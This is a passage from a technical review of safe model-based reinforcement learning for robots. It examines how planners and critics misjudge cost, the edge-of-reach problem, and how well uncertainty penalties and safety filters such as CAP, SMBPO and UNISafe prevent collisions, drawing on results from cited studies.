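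A cost critic learns the cost of a state partly from its own estimate for the next state, so an underestimate beside a hazard also lowers the estimates for the states that lead there. Reward critics are biased towards overestimates because the agent picks the action with the highest estimate. A safe RL agent can have both biases at once and favour actions that look more rewarding and less dangerous than they are.

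The two algorithms in the study adjust the policy in small steps towards lower estimated cost whenever that estimate exceeds the limit, rather than comparing every action and taking the minimum. The paper argues that the effect is the same, but to show this for small steps, it assumes that the critic does not overestimate cost for the policy that the true costs would have produced. The measured underestimates are therefore stronger evidence than the derivation.

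To correct the bias, the researchers stored unsafe states the agent had visited and added an extra cost to similar states. They adjusted the amount by comparing the critic's estimates with costs measured in real episodes, and the average error came close to zero. Adding the same constant to every estimate worked less well, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. A constant cannot correct the ranking of actions, which may be why the larger one did not help.

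### Planners with similar optimism

If planners exploit errors, a more powerful optimiser should produce more plans that the model overrates. Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, compared four planners and found no sign of this. One of them, successive convexification, repeatedly approximates the planning problem near the current plan with a simpler one that a standard solver can solve. It follows the model's gradients, which show how to change each action to improve the prediction, so it might be expected to find errors that random sampling misses. A second planner started this procedure from a sampled plan, and the other two only sampled.

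All four planners used models trained on fixed recordings of two levels of the Goal task from *Safety-Gymnasium*. In the harder level, the robot must also avoid vases. An episode ends at the first violation. With plans of 10 steps, the predicted return was too high by 2.05 to 2.19, depending on the planner. The overestimate was 2.20 to 2.44 with 20 steps and 2.41 to 2.56 with 30 steps.

Younger attributes this shared optimism to the network that estimates the return beyond the end of the plan. Its training emphasised the best outcomes in the data, which likely biased its estimates upward for any planner. But the comparison cannot rule out that all four planners exploited the model to a similar extent, because they all selected their plans with the same model. A plan chosen without the model would have helped to test this. The figures also cover only return, and planners that are equally optimistic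 about return could still differ in how far they underestimate danger.

Younger's violation data are more relevant to safety. The model predicted the distance to the nearest hazard, and the planners looked for plans that respected a safety margin. Between 93 and 98 per cent of each planner's violations followed a plan that the model had rated as breaking the safety condition, usually because the planner had found nothing better. These final plans therefore did not exploit an error in the model. However, an earlier plan that the model wrongly rated as safe could have brought the robot so close to a hazard that every later plan failed the check.

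Violations without any warning in the previous 10 steps, which correspond to the five missed routes in the example, were rare. In 720 episodes each, the two sampling planners had 5 and 6 such violations when they drew 512 action sequences per round, and 7 and 13 when they drew 128 times as many. Exploitation of the model's errors would cause such an increase, but the numbers are too small to rule out chance. On the easier task, the cross-entropy planner's total violation rate rose from 18 to 26 per cent with the larger search, while the other planner's rose only from 23 to 24 per cent. On the harder task, the larger search made little difference to either planner's rate.

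Spieler and Behnke (*Dream-MPC*, 2026) also looked for exploitation of model errors and found little. Their planner takes a few action sequences from a trained policy and improves each one by following the model's gradients. On a task in which a two-part pendulum must swing itself upright, predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers suggest that predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step kept the errors small.

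The small search may be another reason. In this version, Dream-MPC compared five sequences and improved each once, which took 75 predictions per decision. A conventional sampling planner in the same experiments used 120,000. By the formula above, selection has little effect among five candidates that already resemble the policy's normal behaviour. When Spieler and Behnke used more improvement steps or longer plans in a related version, performance fell on some tasks, and they suspect inaccurate predictions were the cause. They measured the gap between predicted and actual return on only one task, which had no safety constraint.

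### Failures that persist with perfect dynamics

Some failures that researchers had blamed on model errors also occur when the model has no errors. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) studied agents that learn a model from a fixed dataset and then train a policy inside it. They replaced the learned dynamics with the simulator's true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. Performance collapsed on most tasks, though it should have improved if model errors were the main problem.

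The table shows three of their nine tests, all using simulated robots that run or hop and recordings of a moderately good policy. Results are scaled so that an expert scores about 100. RAVL is the researchers' own method.

| Robot | Existing method, learned dynamics | Existing method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned dynamics | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
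| Hopper | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Walker2d | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Sims and colleagues traced the collapse to the length of the imagined rollouts. To keep errors from compounding, these agents start from a recorded state and imagine only a few steps. A critic then learns the value of each action with the update

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)).

The left side is the value being trained, and the right side uses the critic's own estimate for the next state. Suppose a rollout has five steps, and no policy can reach a certain state from the recorded data in fewer than five. That state can appear as s′ at the end of a rollout, but never as s. The critic therefore uses its estimate for that state to train its estimates for other states, but training never corrects the estimate itself. If the initial estimate is too high, the policy learns to head for that state, and the overestimate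 spreads to the states before it. The paper calls such states edge-of-reach.

The estimated values in these experiments grew enormously during training. Wrong rewards could explain this only if the model had predicted rewards of around 100 million, but its predictions stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true rewards. In a simple two-dimensional task with perfect dynamics, the policy moved towards an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of the reward. Supplying the correct values at 0.4 per cent of the states fixed the problem completely.

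The existing methods worked with learned dynamics because they penalise uncertain predictions, and the model tends to be uncertain far from the recorded data, where edge-of-reach states also lie. With true dynamics there is no uncertainty, so these methods apply no penalty. RAVL instead trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate, which keeps untrained values from appearing high whether or not the dynamics are accurate.

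This is still a selection effect, since training steers the policy toward states that the critic overrates, but a better dynamics model would not fix it. A cost critic trained on short rollouts could have the same fault and rate states it was never trained on as safer than they are, though Sims and colleagues tested only rewards. They also note that the learned models for these benchmarks are very accurate. Model errors could matter as much as the critic's errors, or more, on tasks with harder dynamics, such as those with many collisions.

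The edge-of-reach problem cannot explain Tian and colleagues' results. Their planners scored each plan by its predicted final state, without a critic, so they had no untrained value estimates to exploit.

### Telling exploitation from plain error

When a plan that the model rated highly fails, the planner may have exploited the model's errors or only inherited them. Exploitation is the better explanation if the model is much more wrong about the plans the planner chooses than about comparable plans chosen in some other way, or if the gap between prediction and reality widens as the same planner searches longer. If the model is equally wrong about all of them, the planner has inherited an error. In Tian and colleagues' Wall task, the gap clearly widens with longer search. The Doom model at its lowest temperature would not be much more wrong about the planner's chosen plans than about comparable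 ones.

To check whether the planner had missed a better plan, Jia and colleagues used the model to score a plan known to work and compared that score with those of the planner's candidates. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block into place, the known solution ranked above every recorded candidate in 17 of 20 failures, so those failures came from too little search rather than from the model. On a set of robot-arm tasks that included opening a door, the known solution never ranked first. On those tasks, distance to the goal separated successes from failures well when measured from the real final images (AUROC 0.94), but little better than chance when measured from the predicted images (0.54). A search four times as large brought the real outcome closer to the goal only in settings like the block-pushing task, where the model ranked the known solution first.

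A fault of the second kind calls for a better model or a planner that stays closer to familiar behaviour. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trained a planner inside a fixed model that predicted a block would stick to the robot's gripper even when the grasp had missed. It then ran the planner, retrained the model on the recorded attempts, including the failures, and trained the planner again. On the harder tasks, the success rate rose from 83.4 to 88.6 per cent with one type of model and from 66.6 to 84.8 per cent with another. The planner's attempts are useful data because they show the errors that its search is likely to find. But the improvement doesn't prove that the planner was exploiting the model's errors, since retraining on the same recordings would also correct an error that affected every plan.

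No study here has made the full comparison for an agent with a cost limit, which would require measuring the cost gap twice with the same model, once for the plans the agent selects and once for similar plans drawn without regard to their predicted cost or reward. Shmueli and Shperberg's HalfCheetah results suggest a difference, since errors measured across the agent's whole memory explained only a tenth of its recent cost gap. Training could have caused this by drawing the policy towards states whose danger the model underestimates, but the same pattern would appear if the policy had merely moved into unfamiliar states.

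## What does penalising uncertain predictions achieve?

An uncertainty penalty makes a plan look worse wherever the model may be wrong, to offset any tendency of planning to favour plans that the model gets wrong. The agent adds a weighted estimate of the model's uncertainty about each step to the predicted cost and keeps the total below the cost limit. The penalty has reduced violations in simulation, in some tests by a large factor. Researchers have also proved that it can keep an agent within its limit, but the proofs assume that the estimated uncertainty is at least as large as the model's true error.

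Suppose a robot with a cost limit of 5 can take a direct route, with a predicted cost of 0, or a detour, with a predicted cost of 1. The robot adds a penalty to each predicted cost, equal to a weight times the total disagreement among the networks in its ensemble. The disagreement is 0.2 for the detour and 3 for the direct route, where the networks' predictions differ on how far the robot will slide. With a weight of 2, the direct route's total is 0 + 2 × 3 = 6 and the detour's is 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4, so the robot takes the detour. With a weight of 1, the direct route's total is 3, which is within the limit. The calculation does not include the real danger of the direct route, so with a weight of 2 the robot takes the detour even if the floor on the direct route is unfamiliar but harmless.

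Two algorithms from 2020 penalise uncertainty only through the reward. Both learn from fixed recordings, so they cannot correct a wrong prediction by trying it out. MOPO, by Yu, Thomas and colleagues, subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from the predicted reward. MOReL, by Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues, ends an imagined rollout with a large penalty as soon as its networks disagree by more than a threshold. With MOPO, a high enough reward can make up for any amount of uncertainty. A cost limit prevents this, because a plan that exceeds the limit fails regardless of its predicted reward.

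### From imagined cost to a bound on real cost

Ma and colleagues extended MOPO's analysis to agents with a cost limit in 2021. They acknowledge earlier agents that penalised uncertainty to avoid collisions. Their own method, CAP (short for conservative and adaptive penalty), added a proof that covers any bounded cost and a rule for adjusting the weight during training. The proof rests on this inequality:

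Jᶜ(π) ≤ Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ ( c(sₜ, aₜ) + γ β u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

The left side of the inequality is the policy's real cost. Ê is an average over imagined rollouts, u is the penalty for uncertainty, and β is at least as large as the total future cost from any state. If the right side is within the limit, the real cost is too.

The inequality comes from the simulation lemma, which shows that a wrongly predicted next state matters only to the extent that it changes the future cost. The agent does not know the true future cost, but that cost cannot exceed β, so the mistake adds at most β times the error in the transition probabilities. This error is also unknown, so the inequality uses u in its place. CAP's inequality averages over imagined states, rather than the states that the real system visits as in CA-MAMBA's formula for the cost gap, so the agent can compute the right side before it acts.

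This holds only if u(s, a) is at least as large as the true transition error for every state and action. The proof also assumes the cost function is known. In their larger experiments, Ma and colleagues trained a network to predict the cost, and the inequality does not account for that network's errors.

The penalty can be large. If the cost of each step is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, the future cost can reach 100, so β may have to be 100. An uncertainty of 0.01 then adds 0.99 × 100 × 0.01, or about 1, to the cost of a step, which is as much as a violation adds.

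When the agent can count its visits to each state and action, Ma and colleagues' visit-count bound gives a u that is large enough with high probability. They multiply the number inside the bound's logarithm by K so that it covers all K rounds of training at once.

Ma and colleagues tested CAP on a grid with 64 squares and four moves, over 30 rounds of 500 steps. With an accepted failure probability of 0.1, u would be about 1.3 even if the agent spread all 15,000 steps evenly over the 256 combinations of square and move. The cost limit was 0.1, apparently an average per step. Reducing u to 0.01 would take about a million visits to each combination. Ma and colleagues concede that the planning problem might have no solution with this penalty.

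### Adjusting the weight from measured cost

In practice, CAP therefore uses u = κ/√n on the grid, where n is the number of visits and κ is an adjustable weight. On larger tasks, it multiplies κ by an estimate from the networks. After each episode, it compares the measured cost with the limit d:

κ ← max( 0, κ + α ( Jᶜ − d ) ).

With a step size α of 0.01 and a cost limit of 152, an episode with a cost of 160 raises κ by 0.08, and an episode with a cost of 144 lowers it by the same amount. CA-MAMBA also learns from measured cost, but it adjusts the penalty weight on cost rather than on uncertainty, as CAP does.

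The rule makes CAP usable but removes the guarantee, because it lowers κ whenever the agent's cost is below the limit, even if the smaller penalty no longer covers the model's error. If the limit is zero, the rule can never lower κ, because an episode's cost cannot be negative.

On the grid, a fifth of all moves slipped in a random direction, and every square had its own random chance of a reward and a cost. Ma and colleagues solved each planning problem exactly and repeated the experiment on 100 random grids. The table gives averages. Violations are the number of policies during training that exceeded the limit of 0.1.

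| Weight κ | Return | Cost | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.494 | 0.098 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.454 | 0.089 | 0.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.468 | 0.091 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.468 | 0.094 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.097 | 10.2 |

The adaptive version had no violations on any grid, and its return was almost as high as without a penalty. Ma and colleagues take this as confirmation of their theorem, but the theorem applies to the much larger penalty they had replaced. The starting weight may explain part of the result. CAP tries a high value such as 10 and halves it until the planning problem has a solution. It therefore begins with nearly the largest penalty it can use, when the model is least accurate. The largest fixed weight in the comparison was 0.1. According to the paper's appendix, the first policy may exceed the limit, which is hard to reconcile with zero violations unless the count excludes that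 policy.

### Running and racing

Ma and colleagues then tested CAP on two larger tasks. In HalfCheetah, the cost is the robot's speed, and the limit of 152 is half the average speed of an agent trained without a constraint. In Car-Racing, the agent sees the track from above, the cost is the number of skids, as in SafeDreamer's tests, and the limit is 0. Training lasted 100 episodes in HalfCheetah and 200 in Car-Racing.

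| Weight κ | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: cost | HalfCheetah: violating episodes | Car-Racing: return | Car-Racing: cost | Car-Racing: violating episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1,456 | 144 | 1.7 | 21.7 | 0.4 | 93.3 |
| 10 | −37 | 5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 52.0 |
| 1 | 1,093 | 112 | 0 | 6.2 | 0.4 | 30.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,774 | 180 | 70.0 | 35.4 | 2.3 | 149.0 |
| 0 | 1,588 | 198 | 80.0 | 26.9 | 9.3 | 184.0 |

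Without a penalty, the planner had a limit of 152 on imagined cost, but the real cost was 198, so imagined cost alone was a poor guide to real cost. In HalfCheetah, the adaptive penalty reduced the number of episodes that violated the constraint from 80 to 1.7. A model-free algorithm with a learned weight on cost reached a similar return, but it took ten times as many steps and violated the constraint in 108 episodes.

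The case for adapting the weight is weaker than the case for having a penalty. A fixed weight of 1 led to fewer violations than the adaptive one on both tasks. In HalfCheetah it led to none and still earned three quarters as much return as the adaptive one. In Car-Racing its return was 6.2, barely above the 3.9 of random actions, so the car hardly drove, and Ma and colleagues reasonably compare CAP only with versions that did drive. However, the best fixed weight differs between tasks, and finding it by trial and error also causes violations.

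Neither task shows that the penalty works near a rare hazard. In HalfCheetah, the cost is the robot's speed, which it incurs at every step, so the model had plenty of data on it. CAP's uncertainty estimate for HalfCheetah was also an odd choice. It was the largest standard deviation predicted by any of the five networks, which mainly reflects randomness in the environment and is unreliable far from the training data. For Car-Racing, CAP used the disagreement between networks instead.

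### Planning against the worst prediction

Instead of adding a penalty, an agent can collect several possible outcomes and plan for the worst of them. Thomas and colleagues prove a guarantee of this kind for their algorithm SMBPO. Their theoretical model predicts a set of next states, T̂(s, a), and they call it calibrated if the set always contains the true one. The agent values an action by the worst state in the set:

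Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min{ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) : s′ ∈ T̂(s, a) }.

Once a predicted state is a violation, the agent receives −C at every later step. Suppose that a violation follows at most H steps after the agent enters an irrecoverable state. An unsafe action then earns at most the highest reward for H steps and −C from then on, while a safe one can earn at least the lowest reward for ever. The safe action is always worth more if

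C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 10, C has to exceed 0.106 for every unsafe action to have a true value below zero. If the model is calibrated, its set of candidate next states includes the true one, so an action's worst-case value is never higher than its true value. Any action with a worst-case value of zero or more is therefore safe. If such an action exists, the action that the agent rates highest is also safe, because its worst-case value is at least as high. Far from the recorded data, the set has to be large to contain the true next state, which lowers the worst-case values. There may then be no action that reaches zero, in which case the theorem no longer applies.

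SMBPO, the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues ran, differs from the one in the theorem. An ensemble's few predictions will almost never include the exact next state of a robot whose position varies continuously, so the model is not calibrated in the strict sense. SMBPO also trains on the average over the networks' predictions instead of the minimum. The average worked better, and Thomas and colleagues think the minimum was too cautious and hindered exploration.

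On four simulated walking and running robots, SMBPO achieved returns similar to or better than those of several model-free methods, with far fewer violations. It also had fewer violations than the same algorithm with the penalty C set to zero. This second comparison shows the value of penalising predicted violations, but not of worst-case planning, which neither version used.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, used the worst case for cost but not for reward. Their planner averages the predicted reward over the ensemble, but at each step of a plan it takes the highest cost that any network predicts, so a single network that predicts a collision can rule the plan out. If every plan is ruled out, the planner picks the one with the lowest cost and discounts later costs steeply, which favours plans that delay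 the violation.

In the first 10,000 steps of the easier Goal task with the Car robot, this agent committed 7 violations on average, compared with 104 and 139 for two other planners. On the harder version, it committed 96, compared with 578 and 509. All three planners used the same networks and sampled their predictions in the same way. The other two subtracted a penalty from the reward, while this agent discarded unsafe plans before comparing rewards. The difference in violations is therefore evidence that a separate cost check helps, but it doesn't show how much the worst-case estimate contributed.

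LAMBDA (As et al., 2022), which SafeDreamer later outperformed, favours uncertainty about reward but penalises uncertainty about cost. It samples several plausible world models and trains the agent on the highest return that any of them predicts, while keeping the highest predicted cost within the limit.

### Shorter rollouts where the networks disagree

An agent can also stop using predictions once they become too uncertain. In *Safe Continuous Control with Constrained Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Zanger, Daaboul and Zöllner (2021) add up the ensemble's disagreement along each imagined rollout and end the rollout when the sum passes a limit. A rollout can run for many steps where the networks agree, but may last only a few elsewhere. The method also mixes more real data into training when average disagreement is high.

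On a task in which a four-legged robot runs between walls that it can knock over, Zanger and colleagues' agent accumulated a total cost of 18,000 before it reached a set return within the limit, compared with 385,000 to 527,000 for three model-free methods. However, it kept to its limits a little less steadily than those methods during training, and it performed poorly in preliminary tests on Safety Gym, the predecessor of *Safety-Gymnasium*. Lengthening rollouts on a fixed schedule often led to poor value estimates, sometimes permanently.

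Ending a rollout does not make the plan look dangerous. The agent then relies on its critic's estimate of the remaining cost, which may be affected by the edge-of-reach problem that Sims and colleagues describe.

### Treating uncertainty as a failure

UNISafe, the method in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, goes further and treats a highly uncertain prediction as if it were a crash. It is designed for errors like one in the paper's simulated car example, where the model predicts that the car will jump out of a forbidden region it never entered in training. The predicted state after the jump looks ordinary, so checking predicted states alone would miss the error. UNISafe instead measures the model's uncertainty about the transition, given the current state and action.

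To measure this, the researchers train a separate ensemble to predict the world model's next latent state. Each network k predicts a probability distribution pₖ, and the uncertainty is

u = H( (1/K) Σₖ pₖ ) − (1/K) Σₖ H(pₖ),

where K is the number of networks and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If all the networks predict the same wide range of slipping on gravel, their average is no wider than each prediction, and u is zero. If each predicts a narrow range but in a different place, the average is much wider, and u is large. The formula thus separates missing data from randomness.

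The filter then replaces the safety margin ℓ(z) with

min{ ℓ(z), κ ( ε − u ) },

where κ is a positive constant. The result is negative if the state is a known failure or if the uncertainty exceeds the threshold ε. The safety value function uses this new margin, so the filter also steers away from states that would later force the robot into an uncertain transition. If even the fallback action is too uncertain, the researchers propose that the robot stop and ask for help.

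They set ε by conformal prediction, which calibrates a threshold on held-out data. For a task with 100 held-out trajectories, they find the uncertainty level that 95 per cent of each trajectory's transitions stay below, sort these 100 levels, and take the 96th smallest as ε. For at least 95 per cent of new trajectories from the same source, no more than 5 per cent of the transitions will then exceed ε. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but it doesn't limit how many dangerous, unfamiliar transitions fall below the threshold, because there are no examples of those to calibrate with.

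### How well the threshold works

The simulated car allows a comparison with an exact solution. In one test with no failures in the training data, UNISafe wrongly classified 5 per cent of unsafe states as safe and 7 per cent of safe states as unsafe. A method that judged only how familiar the predicted state looked classified 44 per cent of unsafe states as safe, as the teleporting example would suggest. When the threshold ε was raised by 0.3, UNISafe classified more than half of the unsafe states as safe.

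Another test used 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided an obstacle and a varying number of random trajectories, some of which hit the obstacle. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe states and the share of unsafe states that a filter classifies correctly.

| Random trajectories | Unsafe states in the data | Filter without uncertainty | UNISafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.50 | 0.84 |
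| 10 | 0.6% | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 1.5% | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 500 | 8.9% | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 15.0% | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Penalising uncertainty helped most when the data contained few failures, and made no difference with 500 random trajectories. Better classification did not always make driving safer. With 50 random trajectories, UNISafe kept the car safe when it started from 82 per cent of the difficult positions, compared with 63 per cent for the filter without the uncertainty penalty. Over all starting positions, the figures were 97 per cent for UNISafe and 98 per cent for the other filter.

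In these car experiments, the area outside the arena was safe but not covered by the training data, so the penalty would have discouraged the car from escaping there. The researchers used the car's true position to switch the penalty off outside the arena. A real robot with only a camera would not have that information.

In a harder simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows results over 1,000 starting conditions, including results for two versions of UNISafe with simpler measures of uncertainty.

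| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| With the spread of the networks' mean predictions | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |
| With the largest predicted variance | 64% | 25% | 11% | 39% |

Measuring uncertainty by the spread of the mean predictions led to slightly fewer failures than UNISafe's measure, but the robot ran out of time in more than a quarter of its attempts. The largest predicted variance, which is similar to CAP's measure in HalfCheetah, did worse than UNISafe's measure on every metric.

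On a real robot arm, the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had each toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8 per cent of replays with UNISafe and in 82 per cent with the filter for known failures, even though that filter had a stricter threshold. All 50 sequences were dangerous, so the test could not measure how often UNISafe blocks harmless actions.

The researchers also trained a policy for the block task with a MOPO-style penalty on its reward. The policy failed in 63 per cent of runs, and in 95 per cent when the blocks varied in size, weight and friction. Adding the UNISafe filter reduced these rates to 26 and 36 per cent, though the robot left many more attempts unfinished. They conclude that a soft penalty is not enough for safety. But they report only one penalty weight, and in CAP's experiments one weight led to 80 violating episodes while another led to none. They also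 applied the penalty to the reward without a cost limit to stop the policy from trading safety for progress.

### Measuring error as a distance

The same kind of guarantee appears in recent work. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *WOMBET*, plan with an uncertainty penalty in one task to produce training data for another. They prove that

J(π) ≥ Ê[ Σₜ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ],

so the penalised imagined return is never higher than the real one. The sums run over a fixed number of steps. The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the model's error for every state and action, and that λ is at least L, the most that the future return can change per unit of distance between two states. The bound concerns return, but the same argument with the sign reversed would give an upper limit on cost.

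CAP and WOMBET measure error differently, and neither measure suits collisions well. CAP's theorem compares the probabilities of next states. If the robot's motion has no randomness and the model misplaces the robot by a millimetre, the predicted and real next states do not overlap, and the prediction counts as completely wrong. WOMBET uses the average distance between predicted and real states, so the same mistake gives an error of one millimetre. However, WOMBET's measure requires the future return to change gradually with the state, by at most L per metre. If contact with a pillar has a cost of 1 and stopping a millimetre short has a cost of 0, L is at least 1,000 per metre, and an uncertainty of one centimetre requires a penalty of 10. If the cost jumps at the exact point of contact, no finite L is large enough.

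After planning, WOMBET keeps a trajectory only if its return is high and its average uncertainty is low. A trajectory can therefore be kept even if one step is very uncertain and possibly dangerous. For example, with a threshold of 0.1, a trajectory of 100 steps passes the uncertainty test if one step has an uncertainty of 5 and the others 0.05, since the average is 0.0995. UNISafe applies its threshold to each transition, so it would detect that step.

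On simulated robots, WOMBET needed less than half as much experience in the new task to match or exceed the final returns of agents trained from scratch. Dropping either condition of the filter lowered the return. Kim and Sreenath do not report how many safety violations occurred, so their experiments support the penalty as a way to learn faster but do not show how it affects safety.

### If the penalty is too small

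All these guarantees fail if the estimated uncertainty does not cover the true error. CAP and WOMBET need u to be large enough everywhere, and SMBPO needs its set to contain the true next state. A planner that uses the worst prediction in an ensemble is safe only if the true outcome is no worse than that prediction. Uncertainty estimates based on visit counts can meet the condition with high probability in a small, finite environment, but for neural networks it remains an assumption. Ma and colleagues could have checked the condition on their grid, where they knew the true probabilities, but they report only the resulting violations.

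CAP's inequality also shows how much a shortfall can matter. If e is the true transition error, the real cost may exceed the penalised imagined cost by up to

γ β Ê[ Σₜ γᵗ max( 0, e(sₜ, aₜ) − u(sₜ, aₜ) ) ].

With β = 100, a shortfall of 0.01 on each of ten early steps could add almost 10 to the cost, though shortfalls in states that the imagined policy never visits add nothing.

Planning tends to select the unsafe routes that the penalty misses. In the earlier example with 1,000 routes, the model wrongly rated five unsafe routes as safe, and all five were faster than every safe one. Suppose the penalty catches each of them independently with a probability of 80 per cent. It then catches all five only 33 per cent of the time, so the robot still takes an unsafe route in the other 67 per cent of cases. To bring that figure below 5 per cent, the penalty would have to catch each unsafe route with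 a probability of about 99 per cent.

A larger weight helps if the networks disagree at least a little about the bad route. If they all make the same wrong prediction, the disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero at any weight. CAP's rule would raise the weight κ after the resulting violations, which would steer the robot away from unfamiliar routes where the networks disagree, but not from the route that caused the violations.

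## When does a model's uncertainty fail to mark danger?

An uncertainty penalty can steer a robot away from a hazard only if the model is uncertain about the plans that lead there. Uncertainty depends mainly on the training data and danger depends on the environment, so the two need not coincide. They coincided in several robot experiments, but in a navigation study from July 2026, penalising uncertainty did not reduce collisions and may have increased them.

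### Certain or uncertain, safe or dangerous

The table shows the four possible combinations for a wheeled robot.

| | Safe state | Dangerous state |
|---|---|---|
| **Uncertain prediction** | An empty corner the robot has never visited. The penalty causes a needless detour. | Unfamiliar gravel beside a pillar. The penalty keeps the robot away. |
| **Certain prediction** | Open floor the robot crosses every day. The penalty is close to zero, as it should be. | A polished floor beside a pillar, where all the networks wrongly predict a good grip. The penalty is close to zero, and the robot collides. |

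A confident prediction in a dangerous state does no harm if it is correct. If the model confidently predicts a collision, the planner rejects the plan. A confident but incorrect prediction of safety is harmful, and no penalty weight can correct it.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a model's uncertainty rose during harmless events as well as before a failure. A technician remotely operated a two-armed robot that handled cables in a data centre. The researchers trained the model only on successful runs and measured its uncertainty as the range of next states it predicted. Uncertainty was lowest while the grippers were empty and the robot had no cable to drop. It rose during three harmless, abandoned attempts to grab a cable, because such attempts were rare in the training data. It then rose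 quickly when the robot pulled at a cable that was already plugged in, and stayed high until the robot dropped the cable. Uncertainty returned to normal once the fallen cable was out of view.

Needless caution can stop a robot from finishing its task. *When World Models Lie* tests UNISafe, a filter that treats high uncertainty as a failure, on a simulated arm that must place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. UNISafe kept classifying harmless states as unfamiliar and handing control to its fallback policy, until the arm stalled. When mismatches were introduced between the model and the simulator, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, but it left many attempts unfinished. But in the paper's slippery-road test, the same measure of uncertainty stayed below the threshold until the car crashed.

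### How networks agree on a wrong prediction

Networks with the same design and training data can make the same mistakes, and so agree when they are wrong. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found another cause in models that learn from camera images. They trained latent models on four simulated tasks, such as running and hopping, along with five extra networks whose disagreement measured uncertainty. Each model predicted 50 steps ahead from the starting points with the most disagreement, and the researchers ran the same actions in the simulator. The disagreement soon fell to the level of familiar situations, but the error in the predicted body positions kept growing.

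Berger and colleagues suggest that the imagined states drift towards situations common in the training data. The networks make similar predictions for those situations, but the real robot is no longer in such a situation. The models also overestimated reward. The researchers did not measure cost, but a safe agent that adds up disagreement over a long plan could miss most of the error in the same way. A threshold applied to every step, as in UNISafe, might still detect the high disagreement at the start.

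Disagreement also cannot reveal a hazard that is missing from the networks' input. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), the planner's latent state did not distinguish between paired scenes with and without a block. The safety filter trained on that latent state separated none of the pairs, and an ensemble with the same input would have much the same uncertainty for both scenes. A latent state trained specifically for safety did retain information about the block.

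### A robot among moving obstacles

Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, directly tested uncertainty as a warning of collisions. A simulated robot had to reach a goal in a 10-by-10-metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles, placed at random in each episode. Its lidar measured distances along 32 laser beams, each with a range of 5 metres. The robot also received noisy readings of its own speed and the direction and distance of the goal, but no information about how the obstacles were moving. A collision ended the episode.

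Wang trained four models on the same 200 recorded episodes and used each with the same planner. At every step, the planner sampled 50 action sequences, predicted 10 steps ahead and chose the sequence predicted to end closest to the goal, with a small penalty for large actions. The table shows results over 200 test episodes per model.

| Model | Prediction error | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
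| Latent model with memory | 0.720 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three networks | 0.898 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics formula with a learned correction | 1.176 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Single network without physics | 1.470 | −2.15 | 14% |

The latent model had half the single network's prediction error but earned about the same reward. The ensemble was also more accurate than the single network but performed much worse. Similarly, when Wang increased the single network's training data from 25 to 400 episodes, its error fell from 3.42 to 1.01, but its collision rate fell only from 16 to 14 per cent.

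The planner's objective explains much of this. It included no penalty for collisions, so the planner would choose a path through an obstacle if that path ended closest to the goal. Better predictions could not make it avoid obstacles. Wang's test of equal performance could also miss safety differences, because it treated average rewards within 1.0 as equivalent. Reaching the goal adds 5 to the reward and a collision subtracts 5, so turning 10 successes in every 100 episodes into collisions would lower the average by only about 1.0. The result does not show that accuracy is unimportant to a planner with a cost limit.

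Wang then kept the model and planner fixed and added a risk term to the objective, using one of four signals:

- **Uncertainty** is the networks' average disagreement along the plan.
- **The collision predictor** is a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps, each labelled with whether a collision followed immediately.
- **Time to contact** is the number of steps before the predicted path comes within 40 centimetres of an obstacle.
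- **Distance** is the smallest gap between the predicted path and any obstacle.

Every condition used the same 200 starting situations. The table gives the collision rates.

| Weight on the risk term | Uncertainty | Collision predictor | Time to contact | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Wang also measured the linear correlation between the model's uncertainty and the robot's closeness to the nearest obstacle, using about 50,000 states the robot had visited. The correlation was 0.11 overall, 0.04 in open areas, 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones.

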